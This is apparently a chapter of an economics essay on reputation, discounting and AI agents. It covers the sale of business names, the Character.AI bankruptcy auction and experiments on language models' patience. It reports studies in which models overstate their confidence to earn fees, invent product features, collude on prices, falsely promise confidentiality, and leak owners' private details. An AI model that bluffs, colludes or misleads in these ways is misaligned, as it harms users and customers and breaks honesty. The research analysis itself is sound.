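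David Kreps had this idea in 1990. In his model, as *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) describes it, owners look after a name because they want to pass it on to the next owner, so a reputation can outlast the people who earned it. But the name has value only as long as customers believe in it. If customers expect the name to mean nothing, nobody will pay for it, owners won't protect it, and the customers will be right. Kreps's theory allows both outcomes, so the owner of the phone shop can't use it to predict whether s will be 0.8 or zero.

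*The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) applies the idea to owners close to retirement. They stop making an effort in their last period if there is no market for names. A market gives them as much incentive as young owners, because a success raises the price they can get for their name.

### Who buys a good name

That result concerns the seller. Customers also need to know what the buyer will do, and the theory is less comforting about that. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) finds that when customers can't see that a business has changed hands, owners always trade names, but good owners are never the only ones who buy good names. *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard* (Filipovich, 2002) explains the intuition. If only good owners bought good names, customers would go on trusting such a name after a failure or two. That forgiveness is worth most to a bad owner,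 since a good owner needs it less and could build a good name without paying for one.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) describes a more worrying pattern in a market with competent firms, which can choose to make an effort, and inept ones, which can't. When a firm leaves, newcomers compete to buy its reputation. Competent newcomers tend to buy an average reputation and improve it, while inept ones buy either a poor reputation or an excellent one, which they then run down.

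In the phone shop example, a bad buyer can outbid a good one. Suppose the shop's good name adds $20 to the price of each phone, and two people want to buy the shop, both as impatient and as likely to leave as the present owner. One will fit good batteries and values the name at $7,460. The other will fit cheap ones and collect $35 a day for two years, which is worth about $11,200, so the second buyer wins the auction. But an honest buyer who discounts at 5% and plans to stay would pay up to $149,600 and outbid both. An auction therefore protects customers only if a patient buyer with enough money takes part.

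Hakenes and Peitz reach a more optimistic conclusion for businesses whose customers notice the new owner. Their example is a German doctor who sells a practice on retirement. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees but are more likely to leave. According to a guide for doctors, an estimated 30% of these patients switch after a practice changes owner. A good new doctor keeps them for years, but a bad one loses many of them after a treatment. Good doctors therefore bid more for practices with many privately insured patients, and in the model patients are right to stay after the sale.

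This works because patients learn quickly how good the new doctor is. A business that runs on an AI agent may be closer to the market in *What's in a Name?*. The day after a sale, the agent can have the same name and manner, and customers may not know that somebody else now writes its instructions. But any honesty that comes from the model's training also survives the sale, unless the buyer replaces or retrains the model.

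Customers who know that anyone can buy a name may also trust names less. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) found that owners who can sell their trademarks earn less from their reputations while they are still working. With discounting, everyone in the paper's model ends up worse off, because the lower earnings come before the sale. In the phone shop, the chance of a sale raises the multiplier from 373 to 861. But if it also made customers care so much less about the name that L fell by more than 57%, the owner would have less reason to behave well than with no chance of a sale.

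Filipovich is even more pessimistic. He mainly studied economies that end at a known time, and found that trading names in them never improved quality and sometimes made it worse. A good name is worth money only if it distinguishes its owner from other sellers, which in his model requires some of them to cheat. He finds that their cheating cancels out any improvement by the departing owners. Models that differ slightly from his in how customers learn give the opposite answer, so we can't tell from theory whether selling names makes sellers more honest overall.

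### Damage that the buyer can't see

All the gains in the table depend on the price falling when the reputation suffers. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) shows that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. But cheap batteries look like a success for two years. If the buyer of the phone shop can't tell them from good ones, the price doesn't fall, and s is zero for this kind of damage. The loss then counts as 53 L again, or as nothing if the owner is sure to leave before the batteries fail.

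The sale can even create a new temptation. The cheap batteries add $5,475 to the shop's yearly profit, so if buyers pay three times yearly profit for a shop like this, the batteries raise its price by about $16,400. The seller gains by giving up what the buyer can't check, as with the invisible investments in Stein's model.

A buyer can protect itself by opening a few phones or reading the agent's record of the parts it ordered. It can also hold back some of the price for two years, or make the seller guarantee the batteries in the contract and pay if they are faulty. These measures bring s back up, but they take time and depend on the seller still having money later.

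### The sale of Character.AI

A bankrupt seller is often short of both. Character.AI, which runs a platform where people chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. By then it faced lawsuits and investigations over harm to children. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company scheduled an auction of its assets for 1 December and expected to complete the sale around 31 December. After the auction, the old owners had about 30 days left, as in the third row of the table.

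The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was formed in Delaware on 13 November and that Character.AI chose it as opening bidder a day later. Character.AI disclosed only afterwards that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. The company was too new to have a record of its own, so users couldn't tell whether it would build up the brand or run it down.

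The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which covered the chats of more than 21 million American Character.AI accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The objectors pointed out that Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The buyer would not have to follow that policy. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, adds that the buyer could also ignore users' requests to delete their data.

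*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which an AI character posing as a therapist told the tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The chatbot couldn't guarantee this because it had no control over who stored the chats or who might one day own them. Even a model trained to be honest can't keep a promise that only its principal has the power to fulfill.

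The contract also left the buyer with little protection against hidden damage. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the version that the two companies signed on 16 November. Character.AI vouched for its users' consent and its age checks, but these assurances lapsed when the sale closed. A buyer who found a problem in January could not rely on them, so it would have to guess at the damage beforehand and bid less to be safe. Because it would do so whether the seller had been careful or careless, a careful seller gets little reward in the price.

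The contract also called for a court order freeing the buyer from liability for users' past conversations with the chatbots. Such an order makes a troubled business easier to sell, and without a sale the creditors and the users might both have lost more. But because the buyer doesn't have to worry about lawsuits over past harm to users, that harm lowers the price less than it otherwise would.

Jones thinks the AI models themselves may have a hidden defect. If Character.AI trained them on children's chats that it had no right to use, deleting the chats would not remove what the models had learned. In earlier cases, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. A buyer can't detect this risk by trying the chatbots. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the sources of its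 training data, and Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has examined those records. The auction took place only 50 days after the bankruptcy filing.

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and characters. The transfer excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

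This last term addresses part of the objection from the attorneys general. The winning bid was also more than three times the opening bid of $10 million, which suggests that the buyer did not mainly want the children's chats. An owner who plans to run the platform for years needs adult users to keep confiding in it, so has some reason to protect their chats too. But users would find it hard to tell if their old conversations were misused. Like the cheap batteries, the misuse might bring in money for a long time before the owner lost any customers.

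The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to high standards of safety and privacy. In the contract of 16 November, the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for after the sale, and it asked for a court order that would impose none without its agreement. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. If the judge made the old privacy policy binding on the buyer, users could enforce it in court and would depend less on how much the buyer cared about keeping their business.

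## Language models told how patient to be, and left to choose

The phone shop example assumed that the AI agent would act on its owner's discount rate. One way to test whether a real language model does this is to write a discount factor into its instructions, change the number, and see whether its behavior changes. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with agents that set prices.

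### One number in the prompt

In the experiment, two agents sell the same product, which costs $1 a unit to supply. In each round, both choose a price at the same time. A formula that the agents can't see then divides the customers. The cheaper seller gets more of them, and if both prices are high, some customers buy nothing. Each agent is told to maximise its discounted profit. Its prompt also includes the unit cost, a discount factor, the pricing plan the agent wrote in the previous round, and a record of up to 100 earlier rounds, including the rival's prices. The agents can't message each other. A run ends once the two prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

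Two sellers who care only about the current round should end up charging about $1.47, the competitive price. A single company that owned both would charge about $1.92. Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing ten times with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. These were the average prices, with the difference from the competitive price:

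| Discount factors of the two agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| 0.95 and 0 | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| 0 and 0 | $1.47 (about 0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |

The pairings differed only in the discount factors, so the instruction very probably caused the differences in price.

Here a patient agent harms the people it deals with, whereas in the earlier cases it helped them. By the experiment's demand formula, about 943 of every 1,000 customers buy when both sellers charge $1.47. At $1.80, only about 817 do, and each pays 33 cents more. The patient seller is maintaining its relationship with its rival, and it has no reputation with customers to protect.

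### Why a patient seller doesn't undercut

Economists usually explain such prices with a trigger strategy. Each seller charges the high price as long as the other does, and returns permanently to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. If there are 1,000 customers a round and both sellers charge $1.80, each earns about $327 a round. A seller that undercuts to $1.61 earns about $364 in that round, but only about $223 in every later round, when both charge $1.47. Undercutting therefore brings a one-off gain G of $37 and a loss L of $104 in each later round.

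By the same condition as for keeping a promise, the seller should hold its price if its discount factor is at least G/(G + L), or about 0.26. A seller with a factor of 0.95 easily meets this condition, and one with a factor of zero cannot.

Keppo and colleagues prove, for a simpler demand formula, that both sellers have to meet the condition and that a higher price takes more patience to sustain. They also prove that undercutting is more tempting when it may go unnoticed. Consistent with this, when they hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient DeepSeek agents in the experiment, the markup fell from 22% to 7%, a larger drop than when they made one agent myopic. Patience was also not enough to keep prices high in a crowded market, where five patient agents ended up only about 3% above $1.47.

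In other respects the agents' prices fit the theory less well. If one seller is myopic, the high price should fall to the competitive level, but the mixed pair's prices stayed 10% above it. In one typical run the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the myopic one about $1.60. The myopic agent would have earned the most in that round by charging about $1.55, but the mistake cost it less than 1% of its profit, so it may simply not have found the better price.

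A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only two discount factors, 0 and 0.95. In theory, agents should be able to sustain $1.80 with a factor of 0.5 but not with 0.2. A model that only recognised one number as "patient" and the other as "impatient" would produce the same table as a model that weighed future profits properly. Keppo and colleagues don't try to determine how the model reaches its prices, since customers pay the same either way.

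The earlier result on which this work builds concerns much simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, and that they do so less when all of them have a lower discount factor. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a value for each price it could charge, given the last prices it saw. After each round it updates the value of the price it chose:

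new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + d × value of the best price next round).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and the discount factor d sets how patient it is. The program calculates with d, so changing d is bound to change what it learns. In a language model's prompt, d is only text and need not affect the model's choices, so it is more surprising that it affected prices at all. The language models also needed far fewer rounds. Patient DeepSeek pairs settled after about 195 rounds on average, while Keppo and colleagues treated a Q-learning program as trained only when its preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds.

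### When the model overreacts

GPT-5-mini responded to the discount factor in the same direction as DeepSeek-R1, but so much more strongly that it hurt its own profits. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the $1.92 that would have earned them the most together. With 1,000 customers a round, each made about $239, hardly more than the $223 they would have made by competing and well below the roughly $337 they would have made at $1.92.

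The myopic pair did even worse. At $1.05, each agent earned only about $23 a round. Either could have more than tripled its profit in that round by raising its own price to $1.33, so the agents were not maximising short-term profit, even though their instructions required it. GPT-5-mini may associate a discount factor of zero with aggressive pricing, but five runs are too few to say much about the cause.

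Other instructions can easily cancel the effect of the discount factor. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, the average price set by two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04 when the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how. A principal who writes a discount factor of 0.95 into a prompt can therefore expect it to influence the agent, but not to make the agent behave like the patient seller in a textbook.

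### What models choose when nobody states a rate

Most principals will never give their agents a discount factor. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, examined what models do without one. They told each of 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The delay was one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later sum ranged from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked every question 20 times, swapping the order of the two options half the time.

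Fish and colleagues estimated each model's discount rate from the cutoff at which it begins to wait. Someone who discounts at a continuously compounded yearly rate r should pass up the $100 and wait a year for any sum above $100 × e^r. Suppose a model always takes the $100 when the later sum is $105 or less, always waits for $107 or more, and is evenly split at $106. Its cutoff is about $106, which implies a rate of about 5.8%. Fish and colleagues tried every rate from 0 to 20% in steps of 0.1 percentage points and chose the one whose cutoffs best matched the model's answers across all four delays. A smaller remaining mismatch means the model's answers are more consistent.

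The implied rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the second-highest rate, 11.3%, and the other 14 models had rates of 7.5% or less. Newer models tended to be more consistent. Adding the user's name to the prompt made no significant difference to the rate in tests with 36 names.

If the rates carried over to other decisions, the choice of model would matter a good deal. If the bracket supplier's harder terms again cost the company $10,000 a year forever, an agent with GPT-5 mini's rate would keep the promise unless breaking it saved more than about $258,000. An agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate would break it for anything above about $83,000. If the saving were $150,000, the agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate would break the promise, although an owner who discounts at 5% would be better off if the agent kept it.

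Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates carry over, and they trust the ranking of the models more than the numbers. It is also unclear whether questions of this kind measure patience. A user who can put $100 in a savings account at 4% should refuse to trade it for $103 in a year, however patient they are. A model that chooses sensibly for such a user may be basing its answers on the interest rate, in which case we could learn little from them about how it would treat a supplier.

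The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, saying that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular yearly interest rate. They tested every whole-number rate from 1% to 20% and offered sums just above and just below the correct cutoff. At 10%, for instance, the cutoff for waiting one year is $110.52, so the model should wait for $111 but not for $110. The 15 models tested this way chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. A model that stuck to its default would have been right about half the time, because it would usually have given the same answer on both sides of the cutoff.

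### How steady is the default?

There is good evidence that a language model will use a discount rate its principal states clearly, at least when the rest of the task is arithmetic. The evidence that each model has a steady level of patience when given no rate is weaker, because the results depend heavily on how researchers ask.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports results from a standard psychological questionnaire, in which people choose 27 times between money today and more money after a delay of days or months. Psychologists usually score it with a formula that values a sum A after D days at A/(1 + kD), so a higher k means less patience. A Claude model and a Gemini model each had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people, so by this measure the models are very patient by human standards. Yet a k of 0.0016 makes $100 today worth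 as much as $158 in a year, while *EconEvals* puts the equivalent sum between $104 and $112. Part of the gap comes from applying a formula for short delays to a whole year. Even so, the two methods would give a company very different figures for an AI agent's discount rate.

Closer testing of two small Qwen3 models found contradictions in their choices. The researchers raised the later sum until the model chose to wait or the sum reached 20 times the immediate one. Asked to reason before answering, the 4-billion-parameter model preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. When it played a patient in treatment for heroin addiction, it took $47 at once over $924 later but chose to wait for $925, though it gave nearly the same argument for taking the $47 both times. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that most of the models it tested, including some that reason at length, did not become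 steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew relative to the delay.

Larger models usually do better. *Temporal Preference Concepts* also gave 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With no deadline in the prompt, Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88% of the time, regardless of the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to pick the second option. It chose the larger sum 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first. Its average over both orders was 55%, which on its own would look like moderate patience.

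When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, so that only the smaller sum could arrive in time, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose that sum every time or nearly every time. Sonnet therefore followed an explicit horizon well even though it had no real default without one. The Claude models may have been using a crude rule, since they chose the early money for every deadline under ten years and then switched abruptly.

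All of these experiments used imaginary money, so the models lost nothing by choosing badly, and they were probably trained on many textbook questions of the same form. The pricing experiment is still better evidence about conduct than a questionnaire, because the agents faced their rival's responses to their prices. The models tested are also quickly becoming outdated. None of the experiments includes models released in the autumn of 2026, which should have more consistent defaults if the trend in *EconEvals* has continued.

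### Vague instructions and hidden adjustments

A manager is more likely to tell an agent to "think long-term" than to give it a discount rate of 5%. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such vague instructions on 12 models. They prompted each model to be future-oriented and, separately, to be present-oriented. Under each prompt, the model went through eight choices between an earlier and a later payment, both about 20 cents, and reported where it would first accept the later one. The answers could imply a discount factor from 0.62 to 0.95, so switching prompts could change a model's measured discount factor by at most 0.33.

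Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented, and Grok-3 gave the same answer regardless of the prompt. These models are old, and the stakes were tiny. The scale is also too coarse to measure a business's patience, since a discount factor of 0.95 over three or four weeks amounts to a yearly discount rate of more than 90%. Still, the contrast with *EconEvals* suggests that a principal who cares about the agent's horizon should specify it as a number.

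Describing the principal to the agent is even riskier. In the Qwen3 tests, the larger model became more patient when it played the heroin patient and reasoned before answering, although real heroin patients in such studies discount the future more steeply than other people. Its explanations were about building better habits, so it seems to have drawn on what people write about recovery. An agent told that it works for "a struggling airline" could similarly follow what people write about struggling airlines, regardless of the owners' actual discount rate.

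People can change a model's patience through its internal signals as well as through the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts* traces the preference inside a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by copying internal signals from one prompt's processing into another's and checking whether the choice changes. A similar set of middle-to-late layers mattered whether or not the prompt stated a time horizon, but stating one involved more of the network. The result without a stated horizon is tentative because it rests on only ten pairs of prompts. If it is right, an instruction adds to the process that produces the model's default preference rather than replacing it.

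The researchers also changed the model's preference directly by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal signals at one layer. This raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Reversing the pattern made the model's free-form advice more concerned with immediate problems. Stronger changes in the signals made its writing worse. A company that hosts a model could in principle do this to a client's purchasing agent, and the client would find no trace of it in the prompt. The agent's patience would then depend partly on the host, as well as on the client's instructions and the model's training.

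### Owners who leave the rate unstated

When a principal states no rate, an agent may still pick up clues about how patient the principal is. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that a model infers its user's true preferences, which it never observes, from the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and whatever it knows about the user's age or background. The user's impatience might influence the agent this way, even if nobody decided that it should.

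Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found that other traits seem to pass from owners to agents. They studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and their owners can only watch, and compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on Twitter. Agents resembled their own owners more than random users in their topics, values, mood and style. This held even for agents whose owners had written no public description for them. Those owners may have given private instructions that the researchers couldn't see. But pairs that were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others, which fits gradual absorption from everyday use better than a few deliberate settings.

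Luo and colleagues did not include patience among the 43 features they measured, but it could plausibly pass to an agent in the same way, since these agents often have access to their owners' files and messages. An agent that has read its owner's emails about selling the shop in March has the information it needs to disregard what happens to the shop after that. It may also reveal the owner's plans to others. About a third of the agents on Moltbook revealed private details about their owners, including their health and finances. If a purchasing agent told suppliers that its owner was about to leave, they would have good reason to ask for payment in advance.

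Who instructs an agent also matters in bargaining. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that then bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and they depended on the personality of the person who wrote the instructions. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), people also differed widely in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want.

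A patient owner with little of this skill could easily end up with an impatient agent. Even a skilled owner who writes "discount at 5%" has supplied only one of the numbers the agent needs. The prompt in *EconEvals* includes every sum of money. A purchasing agent, by contrast, has to work out for itself that if it breaks a promise, the supplier will impose harder terms that cost about $10,000 a year. If it overlooks this reaction, it will break the promise at any discount rate.

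## A language model that must protect its reputation for honesty

An AI agent can damage its reputation by overstating its abilities as well as by breaking a promise. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an agent that earns a fee for each task and may lose later work if it claims too much. They then put a language model in the agent's place and vary how much weight it should give to that later work.

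### An agent paid by the task

Suppose a software engineer needs a new feature, which is worth $100 to her if it works. She can build it herself, which always succeeds but costs her $50 of effort, or pay an AI agent $10 to try. Some tasks are easy for the agent, and it completes 85% of them. Others are hard, and it completes only 15%. The agent knows which kind it has and reports either high or low confidence. (These are the experiment's numbers, scaled up to dollars.)

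Delegating an easy task is worth $75 to her on average, compared with $50 for doing the work herself. Delegating a hard one is worth $5. She should therefore delegate whenever the chance of success is above 60%.

If the fee goes to the company that runs the agent, that company is the principal and the engineer is a counterpart. The engineer doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever earns the most in fees. She also doesn't know whether it is able, meaning that 80% of its tasks are easy instead of 20%. She revises both beliefs after each report and again after seeing the result, but she sees a result only if she delegates.

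The game lasts two rounds. A strategic agent maximises w times the first fee plus (1 − w) times the second. Arghal and colleagues call this weight δ, but w avoids confusion with a discount factor, for which a high value means patience rather than impatience. The second round can stand for all later business. If the agent could earn the same fee in every later round, w would equal 1 − d, where d is the agent's discount factor. A w of 0.05 then corresponds to a patient agent with a discount factor of 0.95, and a w of 0.65 to an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.35.

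### Why honesty unravels

Suppose the engineer believes that every agent reports truthfully. She then takes a report of high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and she blames any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore bluff by reporting high confidence anyway. It collects the fee, and failure doesn't harm its reputation.

A truthful low report earns the agent nothing today and also makes it look less able, because able agents have fewer hard tasks. If the engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is able, a low report lowers that to 20%, while a high report raises it to 80%. In the last round, the agent loses nothing by bluffing because there are no later fees.

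Arghal and colleagues prove that full honesty is not an equilibrium in either round, because a strategic agent would gain by departing from it. For a similar reason, the manager in Stein's model can't stop inflating earnings. For the first round, Arghal and colleagues assume that the two sides don't get stuck refusing business that would benefit both. Without this assumption, honesty can survive in a few cases where the agent earns the same whatever it reports.

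### Robust, fragile and exposed reputations

How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a bluff would do to its reputation if every strategic agent always reported high confidence. Among agents whose high reports the engineer would still act on, there are three possibilities:

| Reputation | When she still trusts the agent after a bluff | When the agent bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|---|
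| Robust | Whether it succeeds or fails | At any w |
| Fragile | Only if it succeeds | If w is above 0.46 |
| Exposed | Never | If w is above 0.5 |

If an engineer is undecided about the agent's ability but 90% sure that it is honest, a failure after a high report lowers her belief in its honesty to 57%, which is still enough for her to use it again. The agent's reputation is therefore robust, so even a very patient strategic agent bluffs every time. The reputation is fragile if she starts out 70% sure, because the same failure lowers her belief to 26% and she stops delegating.

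The agent's reputation is exposed only if the principal thinks the agent is almost certainly not able. In that case, she acts on a high report only if she is about 85% sure that the agent is honest. But strategic agents send more high reports than honest agents do, so a high report lowers her confidence that the agent is honest, and a success does not fully restore it.

The fragile threshold comes from comparing the two reports on a hard task. If all strategic agents bluff, a low report proves that its sender is honest, so it earns nothing now but secures the next fee, worth (1 − w) × $10. A bluff earns w × $10 now and keeps the next fee only if the agent succeeds, which happens 15% of the time. Bluffing therefore pays if w > 0.85 × (1 − w), which means w above about 0.46. This is the same condition as for keeping a promise, with the fee as G and 85% of the fee as L, so the agent refrains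 from bluffing only if its discount factor is at least 1/1.85, or about 0.54. With an exposed reputation, an agent that bluffs always loses the next fee, so the threshold for w rises to 0.5.

### What patience changes below the threshold

A patient agent with a fragile reputation can't bluff on every hard task, because it would lose too much from a failure. But if it never bluffed, the engineer would treat every failure as bad luck, and bluffing wouldn't hurt its reputation. So it bluffs some of the time, at the rate that makes the engineer indifferent between using it again and not after one failure.

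For the engineer who is 70% sure that the agent is honest, that rate is 33%. If strategic agents never bluffed, a failure would leave her belief at 70%. If they always bluffed, a failure would lower it to 26%. When they bluff 33% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 45%, where she is undecided. This calculation uses only her beliefs and the success rates, so w doesn't affect it.

What does depend on w is how often she forgives a failure, a share f. The agent is willing to bluff only some of the time if both reports earn it the same, which requires

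w = 0.85 × (1 − w) × (1 − f).

| Weight on today's fee, w | Hard tasks on which the agent bluffs | Failures she forgives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 61% |
| 0.45 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.65 | 100% | None |

If an agent became more patient and the engineer forgave failures no more often than before, the agent would stop bluffing. The engineer would then attribute failures to bad luck and forgive them, which would make bluffing worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the agent bluffs as often as before and the engineer forgives more often.

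For some of the principal's beliefs, the equilibrium is different because the agent would lose her trust just by admitting that a task is hard. If she is only 50% sure that the agent is honest, it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks and she never trusts it after a failure. The agent's patience then affects how often she trusts it after a low report, but again doesn't affect how often it bluffs.

Two rounds leave little time to build a reputation, and patience may help more in a longer relationship. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a patient firm that tells each of a long series of one-time customers what it will do. The firm can secure a high payoff by becoming known for keeping its word, if customers are unsure which actions it can take. For example, a courier's customers may not know whether next-day delivery is possible this week. Without such uncertainty,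 the firm may earn little. The model covers promises about the firm's own actions, so it doesn't directly show how an agent would report its confidence.

### What the language model did

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in 2025. They told the model the true chance of success on each task, so it could not overstate its confidence by mistake. They also told it that it was able and strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and that it should maximise its weighted fees. The 56% below therefore measures the model's behaviour when it has permission to mislead, and may be higher than it would be without that permission.

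The experiment covered 25 combinations of the user's beliefs about honesty and ability, each ranging from 10% to 90%, and four values of w. In each of these 100 situations, the model chose a report 20 times for an easy task and 20 times for a hard one. Before choosing, it had to state the fee it expected in each round after each report.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, even though it had information showing it would probably fail them. It almost never understated its confidence on easy tasks, reporting it as high on 98% of them. In theory, a strategic agent may hide that a task is easy, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

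Of the 25 combinations of beliefs, seven gave the agent a robust reputation and nine a fragile one. In the other nine, the user trusted the agent too little for its report to matter in the theory. The rates of bluffing on hard tasks were:

| Reputation | w = 0.05 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile, theory (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
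| Robust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a fragile reputation, bluffing hardly changed across the three lower weights and then rose by about 12 percentage points. The theory also predicts a step, but a much larger one. Since only one weight was above the threshold, the step could lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65. The close match at the lower weights is partly luck, because the theory's rates range from 14% to 93% across the nine fragile combinations, while the model's stayed between 52% and 62%.

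With a robust reputation, bluffing rose by about 16 points, although the theory predicts no step. The model's stated expectations explain why. When the next fee was certain, the model expected to receive only 44% of it on average. When the user was certain to act on a high report, the model put the chance at 68%. When Arghal and colleagues put the model's expectations about the next fee into the theory, it predicted a step of 17 points.

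The model's choices were consistent with these expectations. When its stated fees favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. Some of its restraint therefore came from underestimating how much it could get away with. A more capable model that predicts users better might bluff more.

The form of the question mattered at least as much as w. The model bluffed on 83% of hard tasks when the researchers asked only for the report, and on 71% when they also asked how likely the user was to delegate. In the second case, it barely responded to w. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 did not significantly change models' stated confidence or their decisions to answer. A model may respond to consequences only when the prompt takes it through them.

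Experiments with online merchants suggest that the problem is not limited to gpt-oss-120b. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four language models write product listings in competition with rivals. Although told to be honest, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, and they continued to do so when lying carried no penalty. They cut back sharply when complaints lowered their ratings and sales, provided that, after each fall in their rating, a note prompted them to reconsider their behaviour.

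### Real mathematics questions

A real agent has to estimate its own chance of success. To study this, Arghal and colleagues gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions, asking each one once on its own and once as part of the game, and had the model state its confidence as a number. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers.

Outside the game, the model's average confidence was 82% and it answered 73% of the questions correctly. In the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to about 67%, so its overconfidence doubled. The researchers could not explain the fall in accuracy. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time in the game. More than half of the confidence levels it reported in the game were exactly 100%.

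The comparison treats the model's confidence outside the game as its real estimate, which it may not be. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in four other models, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later stand by an answer than of whether the answer was right. Even so, the game made the reports less useful to anyone deciding whether to delegate. The test had too few difficult questions to show whether w made any difference.

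### What users lose

Arghal and colleagues calculated what the model's bluffing in the first experiment would cost a user who takes every report at face value. On average over the 100 situations, she loses 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to honest agents. Each bluff costs her $45, nearly as much as she gains by delegating two easy tasks.

About 71% of the loss comes from information missing from the reports. Even if the user knows exactly how often agents bluff, she can't tell which high reports are true. She could avoid the other 29% by adjusting to the bluffing, for example by refusing agents with poor reputations. Adjusting helps least when she strongly trusts the agent. If she is 90% sure that it is honest, missing information makes up 95% of the loss.

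More capable agents reduce the harm but don't remove it. If all agents were strategic, the user would be better off working alone unless at least 64% of them were able. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36% of the possible gains.

The loss is 66% at the lowest w and 71% at the highest, so patience seems to protect the user very little. This comparison probably understates the effect of patience, because it assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss arises.

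### A company in a hurry for fees

A company that scores its agent on this quarter's fees gives it something like a high w. Suppose the agent's reputation is fragile and this scoring raises w from 0.25 to 0.65. At the model's measured rates, the agent bluffs on 10 more of every 100 hard tasks. If users delegate each of those tasks, the company collects another $100 in fees, and the users are $450 worse off than if they had done the work themselves.

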